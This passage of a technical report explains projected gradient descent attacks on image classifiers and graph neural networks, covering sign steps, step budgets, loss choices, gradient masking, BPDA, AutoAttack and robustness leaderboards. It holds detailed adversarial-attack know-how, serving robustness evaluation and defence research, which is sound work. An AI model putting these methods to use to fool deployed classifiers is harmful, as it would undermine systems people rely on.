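When the two gradients have opposite signs, one feature rises as fast as the other falls, so the sum $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ stays the same until one gradient changes sign. With very small steps, a start therefore reaches the better corner only if its sum is above $-0.025$, which is true in about 62% of the box. A single random start misses the maximum 38% of the time, three starts all miss it about 6% of the time, and five all miss it less than 1% of the time.

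The gradient at the origin also points away from the corner with a loss of 0.15. The linear approximation therefore predicts that moving there will lower the loss by 0.05, but the move raises it. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations in real networks that likewise had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image.

### The step budget

Each feature can change by at most $K\alpha$ in total. A feature that starts at one edge of its interval must change by $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other, so an attack with random starts needs $K\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$ to be able to cross the ball.

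Suppose instead that $K\alpha = \varepsilon$ and that the gradient for a feature always has the same sign, say positive. BIM starts from the original value and ends exactly at $+\varepsilon$. PGD starts at a random point $u$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If $u$ is positive, as it is half the time, the feature reaches $+\varepsilon$ and stops. If $u$ is negative, the feature ends at $u + \varepsilon$, which lies between 0 and ε and averages $0.5\varepsilon$. The overall average is

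$$\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5\varepsilon) = 0.75\varepsilon.$$

On a linear loss, PGD with this budget would therefore increase the loss by only three quarters as much as BIM on average. The 0.75ε figure is this report's own calculation, but a lemma by Andriushchenko and Flammarion supports it. The lemma gives the average squared size of a perturbation after a random start and a single sign step. For a step of ε, this is $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2$ per feature, which matches the two cases above.

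Published settings vary widely:

| Setting | Start | Steps × size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 8 | Original input | 10 × 1 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Random | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8, training | Random | 7 × 2 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8, hardest test | Random | 20 × 2 | 5ε |
| Durgule | Random | 20 × 0.25ε | 5ε |
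| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, testing | Random | 50 × 0.25ε | 12.5ε |

Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps so that BIM could just reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. Starting from the centre, BIM can reach the edge in ε steps of size 1.

The total step distance is less than 2ε in both settings that Mądry and colleagues used for training. On MNIST, the total of 0.4 can still cross the interval for most pixels if the attack also clips to the valid range, because that interval is then only about 0.3 wide. On CIFAR-10, the seven steps cover 14 of the 16 units between the two edges. If the gradient kept its sign, one pixel value in eight would fall short of the edge, by 2 units at most.

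Longer attacks still lowered accuracy more. Increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and going from 40 to 100 steps reduced the MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Seven steps are almost enough to cross the ball, so the additional CIFAR-10 steps probably helped the attack mainly by letting features change direction.

Changes of direction use up steps, as the two-feature example shows. Five steps of 0.02 from the origin, a total distance of exactly ε, pass through $(0.04, -0.04)$ and end at $(0.1, 0.02)$. The loss there is 0.13, about half the loss reached with five steps of 0.04. The second feature moved down for two steps and back up for two, which left only one step to move it above zero.

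Steps can also be too large. With α = 0.2, or 2ε, every step ends at a corner. From the origin, the attack moves to $(0.1, -0.1)$, then to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, and keeps alternating between the two. These are the two worst corners for the attacker, with losses of $-0.05$ and $-0.35$.

### The cost in gradients

Each step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. FGSM needs one gradient per input, and PGD with $K$ steps from each of $R$ starts needs $K \times R$. Durgule's evaluation uses up to 60 gradients per image. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST used 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which takes up to 2,000 gradients per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 test images. An evaluation can avoid much of this computation by skipping restarts for images that the model already gets wrong.

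Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch. A seven-step attack needs seven gradients with respect to the input before the usual gradient with respect to the parameters, so training takes about eight times as many passes as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used no restarts during training, because training repeats each image many times and the attack starts from a new random point each time.

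### FGSM, BIM and the momentum variant

Most of the closely related attacks differ from PGD in their start, the number of steps or the vector whose sign they take:

| Attack | Start | Steps | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original input | One | Sign of the gradient |
| FGSM with a random start | Random | One | Sign of the gradient |
| BIM | Original input | Several | Sign of the gradient |
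| PGD | Random | Several | Sign of the gradient |
| Momentum variant | Original input | Several | Sign of a running sum of gradients |

Papers do not use these names consistently. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* uses "PGD" for an algorithm that starts at $\delta = 0$, which is BIM in the table. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define PGD to allow a zero or random start. A paper that reports "PGD" without stating the start may therefore have tested only one fixed path per input.

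Repeated steps matter most when the loss is strongly curved. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM and 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. The gap was smaller for their robust MNIST network, which was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 93.2% accurate under 40 steps of PGD.

FGSM with a random start is mainly used to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) starts from a uniform random point and then takes one full step of size ε. As the 0.75ε calculation suggests, a random start makes the final perturbation smaller on average, and this, unexpectedly, seems to be why it helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether the smaller perturbation alone explains the benefit. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with three single-step attacks at ε = 8/255 and measured accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Accuracy was 36.35%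 with ordinary FGSM, 45.60% with a random start, and 45.35% with no randomness and a step of 7/255. In multi-step PGD, a random start also makes restarts possible, since BIM has no random start and follows the same path every time.

The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum $m$ of past gradients, each divided by its 1-norm so that gradients of different sizes count equally:

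$$m^{t+1} = \mu\,m^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients get, and $\mu = 0$ gives BIM. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and a feature's scaled gradients in three successive steps are 0.3, 0.2 and $-0.1$. The running sums are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so the third step still increases the feature, whereas BIM would decrease it. Dong and colleagues set α to $\varepsilon/K$, which keeps the result inside the ball without clipping, but a feature that changes direction cannot end up the full $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

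The main benefit of momentum is that adversarial images transfer better to other models. Dong and colleagues built adversarial images for one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on others. BIM and MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time, and FGSM did so 72.3% of the time. On a related network, Inception v4, BIM succeeded 22.8% of the time, FGSM 28.2% and MI-FGSM 48.8%. Dong and colleagues suggest that BIM overfits to the model it attacks by settling into local maxima that other models do not share.

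### Carlini–Wagner losses

The name of Carlini and Wagner appears in many robustness tables next to PGD, but there it often means a different loss, not a different way of taking steps. Mądry and colleagues, for example, used PGD to optimise the loss that Carlini and Wagner had proposed. (The original Carlini–Wagner attack is a separate algorithm, which uses raw gradients and a penalty on the size of the perturbation.)

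The loss uses the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, the class scores that a network computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the form that Croce and Hein give, it is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

This loss is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is $-2$, and the attacker has to close a gap of 2. Cross-entropy is not linked to the decision this directly, but it worked slightly better on Mądry and colleagues' networks. Their robust CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate under 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 45.8% accurate under 20 steps with cross-entropy.

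### What the sign discards and what it amplifies

If the gradient is $(2, 0.0002)$, the sign step moves both features by the same amount, although the first affects the loss 10,000 times as strongly. This does no harm on a linear loss, because the infinity-norm bound limits each feature separately. But on a curved loss, a tiny gradient is weak evidence of which way the feature should eventually move, so a full step can take it in the wrong direction.

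Tao and colleagues make the same point algebraically. Since $\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = g_i/\sqrt{g_i^2}$ for any nonzero entry, the sign step is an ordinary gradient step with each entry divided by its own size. They warn that this scaling can prevent convergence even on convex problems, the easiest kind in optimisation. For example, if the loss is highest when a feature has moved by 0.03, steps of 0.04 from the original value move it back and forth between 0.04 and 0. The method that *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (2025) calls steepest descent multiplies the sign by the gradient's 1-norm, so its steps shrink as the gradient does. PGD omits this factor, although some later versions reduce α as the attack proceeds.

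Using the sign of the gradient gives α the same units as ε. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned PGD by searching step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε. For raw gradients, which are usually very small, they had to search from 1 to 10,000 and beyond.

Yang and colleagues compared sign steps and raw gradients on a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255 and seven steps. Under sign steps, 86.9% of pixels ended at the bound and the network's accuracy was 43.19%. When they removed the sign operation, 59.1% of pixels reached the bound and many others barely moved. Accuracy was then 44.54%, so the attack was slightly weaker.

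They blamed part of this on clipping, which erases differences in size whenever features reach the bound. Their alternative adds raw gradients to an unclipped running total and clips only the copy that goes into the network. A feature with a large total then leaves the bound only if later gradients strongly oppose that total. This version reduced accuracy to 42.88%, with only 70.6% of pixels at the bound. In 19 further comparisons, covering three datasets and several values of ε, it beat sign steps 17 times, by at most 1.2 percentage points, and tied twice. The gradient sizes that PGD discards therefore contain useful information, but using it improved the attack only slightly in these tests.

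Using the sign can also help when the gradient is tiny. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the true class. Raw gradient steps would shrink too, but sign steps stay the same length. However, if the computer rounds an entry of the gradient to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the feature does not move. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing all the model's logits by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the gradient usable again.

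## Is it the strongest attack that gradients allow?

Mądry and colleagues called PGD "the strongest attack utilizing the local first order information about the network". A first-order attack learns about the loss only through its value and its gradient. FGSM, BIM and the momentum variant all belong to this class. If the claim is true, a single attack can measure a model's robustness to the whole class, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The argument has three steps:

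1. PGD runs from different random starts end at many different local maxima, but the loss at these maxima is nearly the same.
2. Other attacks that use only gradients will not find much higher losses.
3. A network that resists PGD therefore resists every first-order attack.

The second step is a conjecture, and Mądry and colleagues presented it as one. They considered the class broad enough to matter because nearly all deep learning relies on first-order optimisation. They compared the restriction to one in cryptography, where a scheme only has to withstand attackers with limited computing time.

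### The evidence from random starts

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The maxima were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the ε-ball.

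The experiment doesn't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. If 0.003% of starting points led to one, 100,000 random starts would still miss it about 5% of the time. With 784 features, those starting points could fill a box whose sides are 98.7% as long as those of the ε-ball, because such a box has only about 0.003% of the ball's volume. An attack that chose its starting points or directions differently might do better.

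The accuracy figures for their adversarially trained networks give the second kind of evidence:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one start | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 20 starts of 100 steps | 89.3% | – |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% (20 starts of 100 steps) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
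| PGD on a copy without adversarial training | – | 86.0% (7 steps) |

No attack in the table does better than PGD, but this is a narrow test of the conjecture about other first-order methods, because FGSM is a single step of the kind PGD repeats and the Carlini–Wagner row is PGD with a different loss.

The MNIST results also show that similar losses don't guarantee similar outcomes. With 100 steps, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%, so the attack's success depended on the starting point for about 250 of the 10,000 test images.

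The last two rows are transfer attacks, which use the gradients of a different network. They were weaker, as expected, and their strength depended on how closely that network resembled the target. On CIFAR-10, images built on an adversarially trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, while images built on an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect.

### Gradient masking

A network can resist a weaker attack and still have no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture on FGSM images instead of PGD images. The resulting network was 90.3% accurate on clean images and 95.1% accurate under FGSM, but 0.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD. FGSM images built on an ordinary network reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%. An attacker who had never seen the FGSM-trained network would therefore have done far better with FGSM than one with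 full access to it, which would not happen if the network's own gradient pointed in a useful direction.

This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The FGSM-trained network developed it through training. Other defences mask their gradients because of how they are built, whether or not the designer intends it.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros before the image enters the network. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.68 becomes 1111110000, because the value exceeds six of the thresholds. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.71 flips the seventh digit. The derivative of this encoding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. PGD therefore has no gradient to show which way to change the pixel, even though a bound of 0.031 is large enough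 to flip the digit.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, but replaces each jump with a gradual ramp when it computes the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step but useful over many steps. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

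Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the study calls obfuscated gradients, of which it describes three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with thermometer encoding.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly. One defence resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.
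- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. A defence called PixelDefend used a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it, and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 9%.

The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Two other defences held, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

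Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no bound on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.
- A larger bound does not increase the attack's success.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because transferred images reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some defences mask their gradients without showing the signs. The absence of all five therefore does not prove that a defence is sound, although researchers had begun to treat it as proof. Athalye and colleagues had noted that their list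 might not cover every case.

The study of obfuscated gradients refuted the idea that a defence must be robust if it survives PGD on the defence's own gradient. It did not directly refute the conjecture about first-order attacks, because BPDA and averaging still take gradient steps, often with PGD itself, and only change where the gradient comes from.

### How the default settings can fail

Croce and Hein found that PGD could also fail because of two of its usual settings: a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

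With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few steps, often well below what a different step size would achieve. More steps then barely raise the loss, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Cross-entropy causes trouble because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, as the previous section noted. The formula for the gradient shows why:

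$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $z_i$ its logit. The sum covers only the wrong classes, and all their probabilities approach 0 as the true class's probability $p_y$ approaches 1. Suppose a model with two classes gives the true class a logit 5 higher than the other. Then the wrong class's probability, $1 - p_y$, is about 0.007. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, but $1 - p_y$ becomes about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero when it subtracts $p_y$ from 1.

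The CIFAR-10 model from the previous section whose gradients rounded to zero shows how large the error can be. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under an improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy, and 40.22% under a set of four attacks.

Cross-entropy can also prefer the wrong point. It depends only on the probability of the true class, but the model's decision also depends on how the other classes share the rest:

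| Point | True class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy moves from B, which is an adversarial example, to A, which the model classifies correctly. So even if every run of PGD came close to the highest possible cross-entropy, another attack could still fool the model on more images.

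*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by maximising the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. This loss is $-0.10$ at A and $0.05$ at B, so it ranks the two points correctly. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for an untargeted attack and a targeted one. Xie and colleagues tested the resulting attack on 29 of the most robust public models and report that it consistently outperformed other individual attacks.

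### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein proposed as a replacement, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and adds some momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

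After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps between them shorten so that the attack can explore first and then refine what it has found. In the previous section's example, steps of 0.04 jumped back and forth across a maximum at 0.03. Halving the step size twice, to 0.01, lets the attack reach that maximum.

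Croce and Hein also introduced a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the Carlini–Wagner loss by the gap between the largest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third-largest, $z_{(3)}$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x, y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

With the logits from the previous section, 5 for the true class and 3 and 1 for the others, this ratio is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives $-20/40$, which is still $-0.5$, whereas the Carlini–Wagner loss by itself would change from $-2$ to $-20$.

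On average, the loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
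- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, with the same settings for every model. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 52.81% and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. That original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradients per image.

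### Bad settings or bad gradients?

The results of the separate attacks help to show why each defence had looked stronger than it was. These are all CIFAR-10 models with a bound of about 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
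| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

In the first three rows, the gradient was usable and the problem was the default objective. Against feature scattering, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 64.42% with cross-entropy, 48.96% with untargeted DLR and 37.29% with targeted DLR. All three attacks take projected gradient steps on the same network. If "PGD" means the default attack with cross-entropy, other first-order attacks can do much better. If it means the whole family, with any loss, target and step size, these results fit the conjecture, but the claim is much less useful because no single run can test it.

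Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than either version of Auto-PGD against the k-winners-take-all network. This network keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, so its output jumps as the input changes.

Gradient search also has a weakness on MNIST. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, and tied for strongest on the ninth. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD. The network's first layer may explain why. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each of which compared pixels to a threshold. If the lowest threshold is 0.35 and a pixel is at 0.1, then with ε = 0.3 the pixel can rise to 0.4 and cross the threshold, but its gradient is zero until it does.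 A random start puts the pixel above the threshold only one time in 12, whereas a random search such as Square Attack can try 0.4 directly.

This result undermines the expectation that attackers with less information will always do worse. It does not contradict the conjecture as worded, because Square Attack is not a first-order attack.

### Newer work on how to judge PGD

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) defend the fixed-step attack in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Their version starts from the original image, which makes it BIM, and runs for up to 1,000 steps of ε/4. Its results came within 3 percentage points of AutoAttack-style evaluations on CIFAR-10 models and within 1 point on all but one of the ImageNet models, but the gap reached 7 points on CIFAR-100.

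They also found that many of those steps only revisit earlier points. With a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same cycle forever. Stopping at the first repeat gave the same robust accuracy with up to 96% fewer steps. On four of the seven CIFAR models, the attack had begun to repeat within 40 steps for at least half of the images on which it failed. Running the attack for 1,000 steps on an image where it repeats this early tests no more points than running it for 40.

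Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed steps often beat Auto-PGD, but their comparison is doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.35% accuracy under 500 steps of Auto-PGD, while Croce and Hein had reduced the same model to 61.74% with 100 steps. The fixed-step attack reduced it to 62.02%, about the same as Croce and Hein's result, and restarting whenever a cycle appeared lowered this only to 61.92%. AutoAttack reached 59.53%, mostly because of the targeted DLR loss. For this model, random starts added almost nothing, which is consistent with the first step of the original argument, but using a different loss still produced more adversarial examples.

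*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit on forward and backward passes. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, and the comparison uncovered five programming errors. Many implementations return the last point they reach instead of the best one.

Durgule asked whether the path of an attack reveals more than its result, and compared two Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Their average losses after 20 steps were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The data don't support this conclusion, because the losses come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. When both networks were attacked with ε = 0.1, their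 accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, about as close as the losses. The data do show how sharply robustness can fall beyond the bound used in training.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and records the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each one. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under a bound of 8/255. Its developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. In the same table, the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial method has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinary network has 0.0%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same model first in June.

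Progress seems to have slowed, at least on this leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, the newest of which date from 2024. On average, their clean accuracy was 12.0 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network. But when attackers used BPDA to get a better gradient through this operation, RobustBench recorded 73.10%, slightly less than the network achieves without MeanSparse. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used images made to attack the model it was based on. Gradient masking still affects individual results, eight years after the study by Athalye and colleagues.

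AutoAttack looks more reliable for adversarially trained networks without such additions. For the leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, a newer attack called MALT reduced robust accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%. The benchmark restricts randomised defences and those that run an optimisation loop, because they often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness. Besides AutoAttack, its maintainers ask for adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defence.

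Researchers now use plain PGD as one test among several. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for PGD with 20 and 100 steps, but describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

### What attacks and certificates establish

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. If an attack fails, one may still exist that a different search or other settings would find. Failures across more varied attacks are stronger evidence that none exists, but not proof.

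A formal certificate covers every point in the ε-ball, so it holds against any attack, but only for the norm, bound and images it was computed for. It gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 95.32%, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 136 images.

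Certificates are much harder to obtain on CIFAR-10. One model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leaderboard lists no proven figure for the leading model, so its 73.71% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

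## Perturbing node features in graph models

PGD requires an input that can change in small steps, and node features often can. If the attacker keeps the edges fixed, a graph model is a differentiable function of its node features, so the algorithm for images applies almost unchanged. However, the prediction for one node also depends on the features of other nodes, so the attacker can choose which nodes' features to change.

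### The attack with the edges held fixed

Let $f(A, X)_u$ be the model's output for a target node $u$ with label $y_u$. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(A,\, X + M \odot \Delta)_u,\ y_u\big),$$

where the mask $M$ again selects the rows that the attacker controls, and $A$ stays fixed. Each PGD step is

$$\Delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\Delta^t + \alpha\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X L)\big),$$

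and $\Pi$ clips each entry separately, as before. One backward pass gives the gradient for every row of $X$, including the rows of nodes other than $u$. In a two-layer message-passing model, the gradient is exactly zero for any node more than two edges from the target. Those nodes cannot affect the prediction, however large ε is.

A direct attack changes the target node's own features. An indirect attack, which many papers call an influence attack, changes only the features of other nodes.

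Graph papers often call an attack "targeted" if it aims to misclassify a chosen node, even when it does not aim for a particular wrong class.

An image attack gives each image its own perturbation, but all the nodes in a graph share one feature matrix. An attacker who wants to fool many nodes at once needs a single perturbation that works for all of them. If a node has two neighbours with different labels, changing its features might push one neighbour towards the wrong class and make the other's correct prediction more secure. Counting the successes from separate attacks on each node can therefore give a much higher total than an attacker could achieve with one shared perturbation.

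### How much influence each node has

A linear model shows how much each node matters. Without the ReLU, the logits of a two-layer GCN are $\hat{A}^2 X W$, where $W$ combines the weights of both layers. A feature perturbation $\Delta$ then changes the logits by exactly $\hat{A}^2 \Delta W$, which Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) use in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*.

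To make the model choose a wrong class $c$ for node $u$, the attacker has to raise the logit of $c$ relative to that of the true class $y$. Let $q = w_c - w_y$ be the difference between the two classes' columns of $W$, and let $\delta_v$ be the change to node $v$'s features. The score for $c$ relative to $y$ changes by

$$\sum_v [\hat{A}^2]_{uv}\ \delta_v \cdot q.$$

Each term is the linear problem from the section on the infinity norm. The entries of $\hat{A}^2$ are never negative, so the best choice for every node under the attacker's control is $\delta_v = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(q)$. Node $v$ then contributes

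$$\varepsilon\,[\hat{A}^2]_{uv}\,\|q\|_1.$$

Take three nodes in a row, with an edge from each node to itself. Including these self-loops, the end nodes have two connections and the middle node has three. The matrices are

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt6 & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt6 & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt6 \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt6 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.417 & 0.340 & 0.167 \\ 0.340 & 0.444 & 0.340 \\ 0.167 & 0.340 & 0.417 \end{pmatrix}.$$

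The first row gives the weights for an end node: 0.417 for its own features, 0.340 for its neighbour's and 0.167 for those of the node two steps away. If ε is 0.1 and $q$ has a 1-norm of 10, then $\varepsilon\|q\|_1 = 1$, so each weight is also the largest change in the score that perturbing that node's features can cause.

If the true class leads by 0.5, a direct attack on the end node fails because it can reduce that lead by only 0.417. An attacker who controls the other two nodes can reduce it by 0.507, which is enough to change the prediction without changing the end node's own features.

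The number of connections matters too. Let $k_u$ be the number of connections of node $u$, including its self-loop. If $u$ and $v$ are neighbours with no other neighbour in common, then

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_u k_v}}\left(\frac{1}{k_u} + \frac{1}{k_v}\right),$$

so a neighbour with few connections has more influence than one with many. It can even have more influence than the target itself. Consider a target with $k_u = 50$, whose neighbours also have 50 connections each, except for one that is connected only to the target. The target's weight on its own prediction is about 0.030, while the weight of that one neighbour is 0.052.

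A node with many neighbours is hard to attack through any single node, but not necessarily through all the nodes within two steps of it. If every node in a graph has $k$ connections, a node's weight on itself in $\hat{A}^2$ is $1/k$, while the weights in each row add up to 1. With $k = 10$, a direct attack can change the score by 0.1 in the units of the example. An attacker who controls every node within two steps can change it by 1, regardless of $k$.

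Mafi and colleagues reach a seemingly different result, that nodes with more connections get larger perturbations. They limit the Euclidean norm of the total perturbation and try to change the outputs of the whole graph, so the attacker has to divide a shared budget. An infinity-norm bound limits each feature separately, so there is no shared budget to divide.

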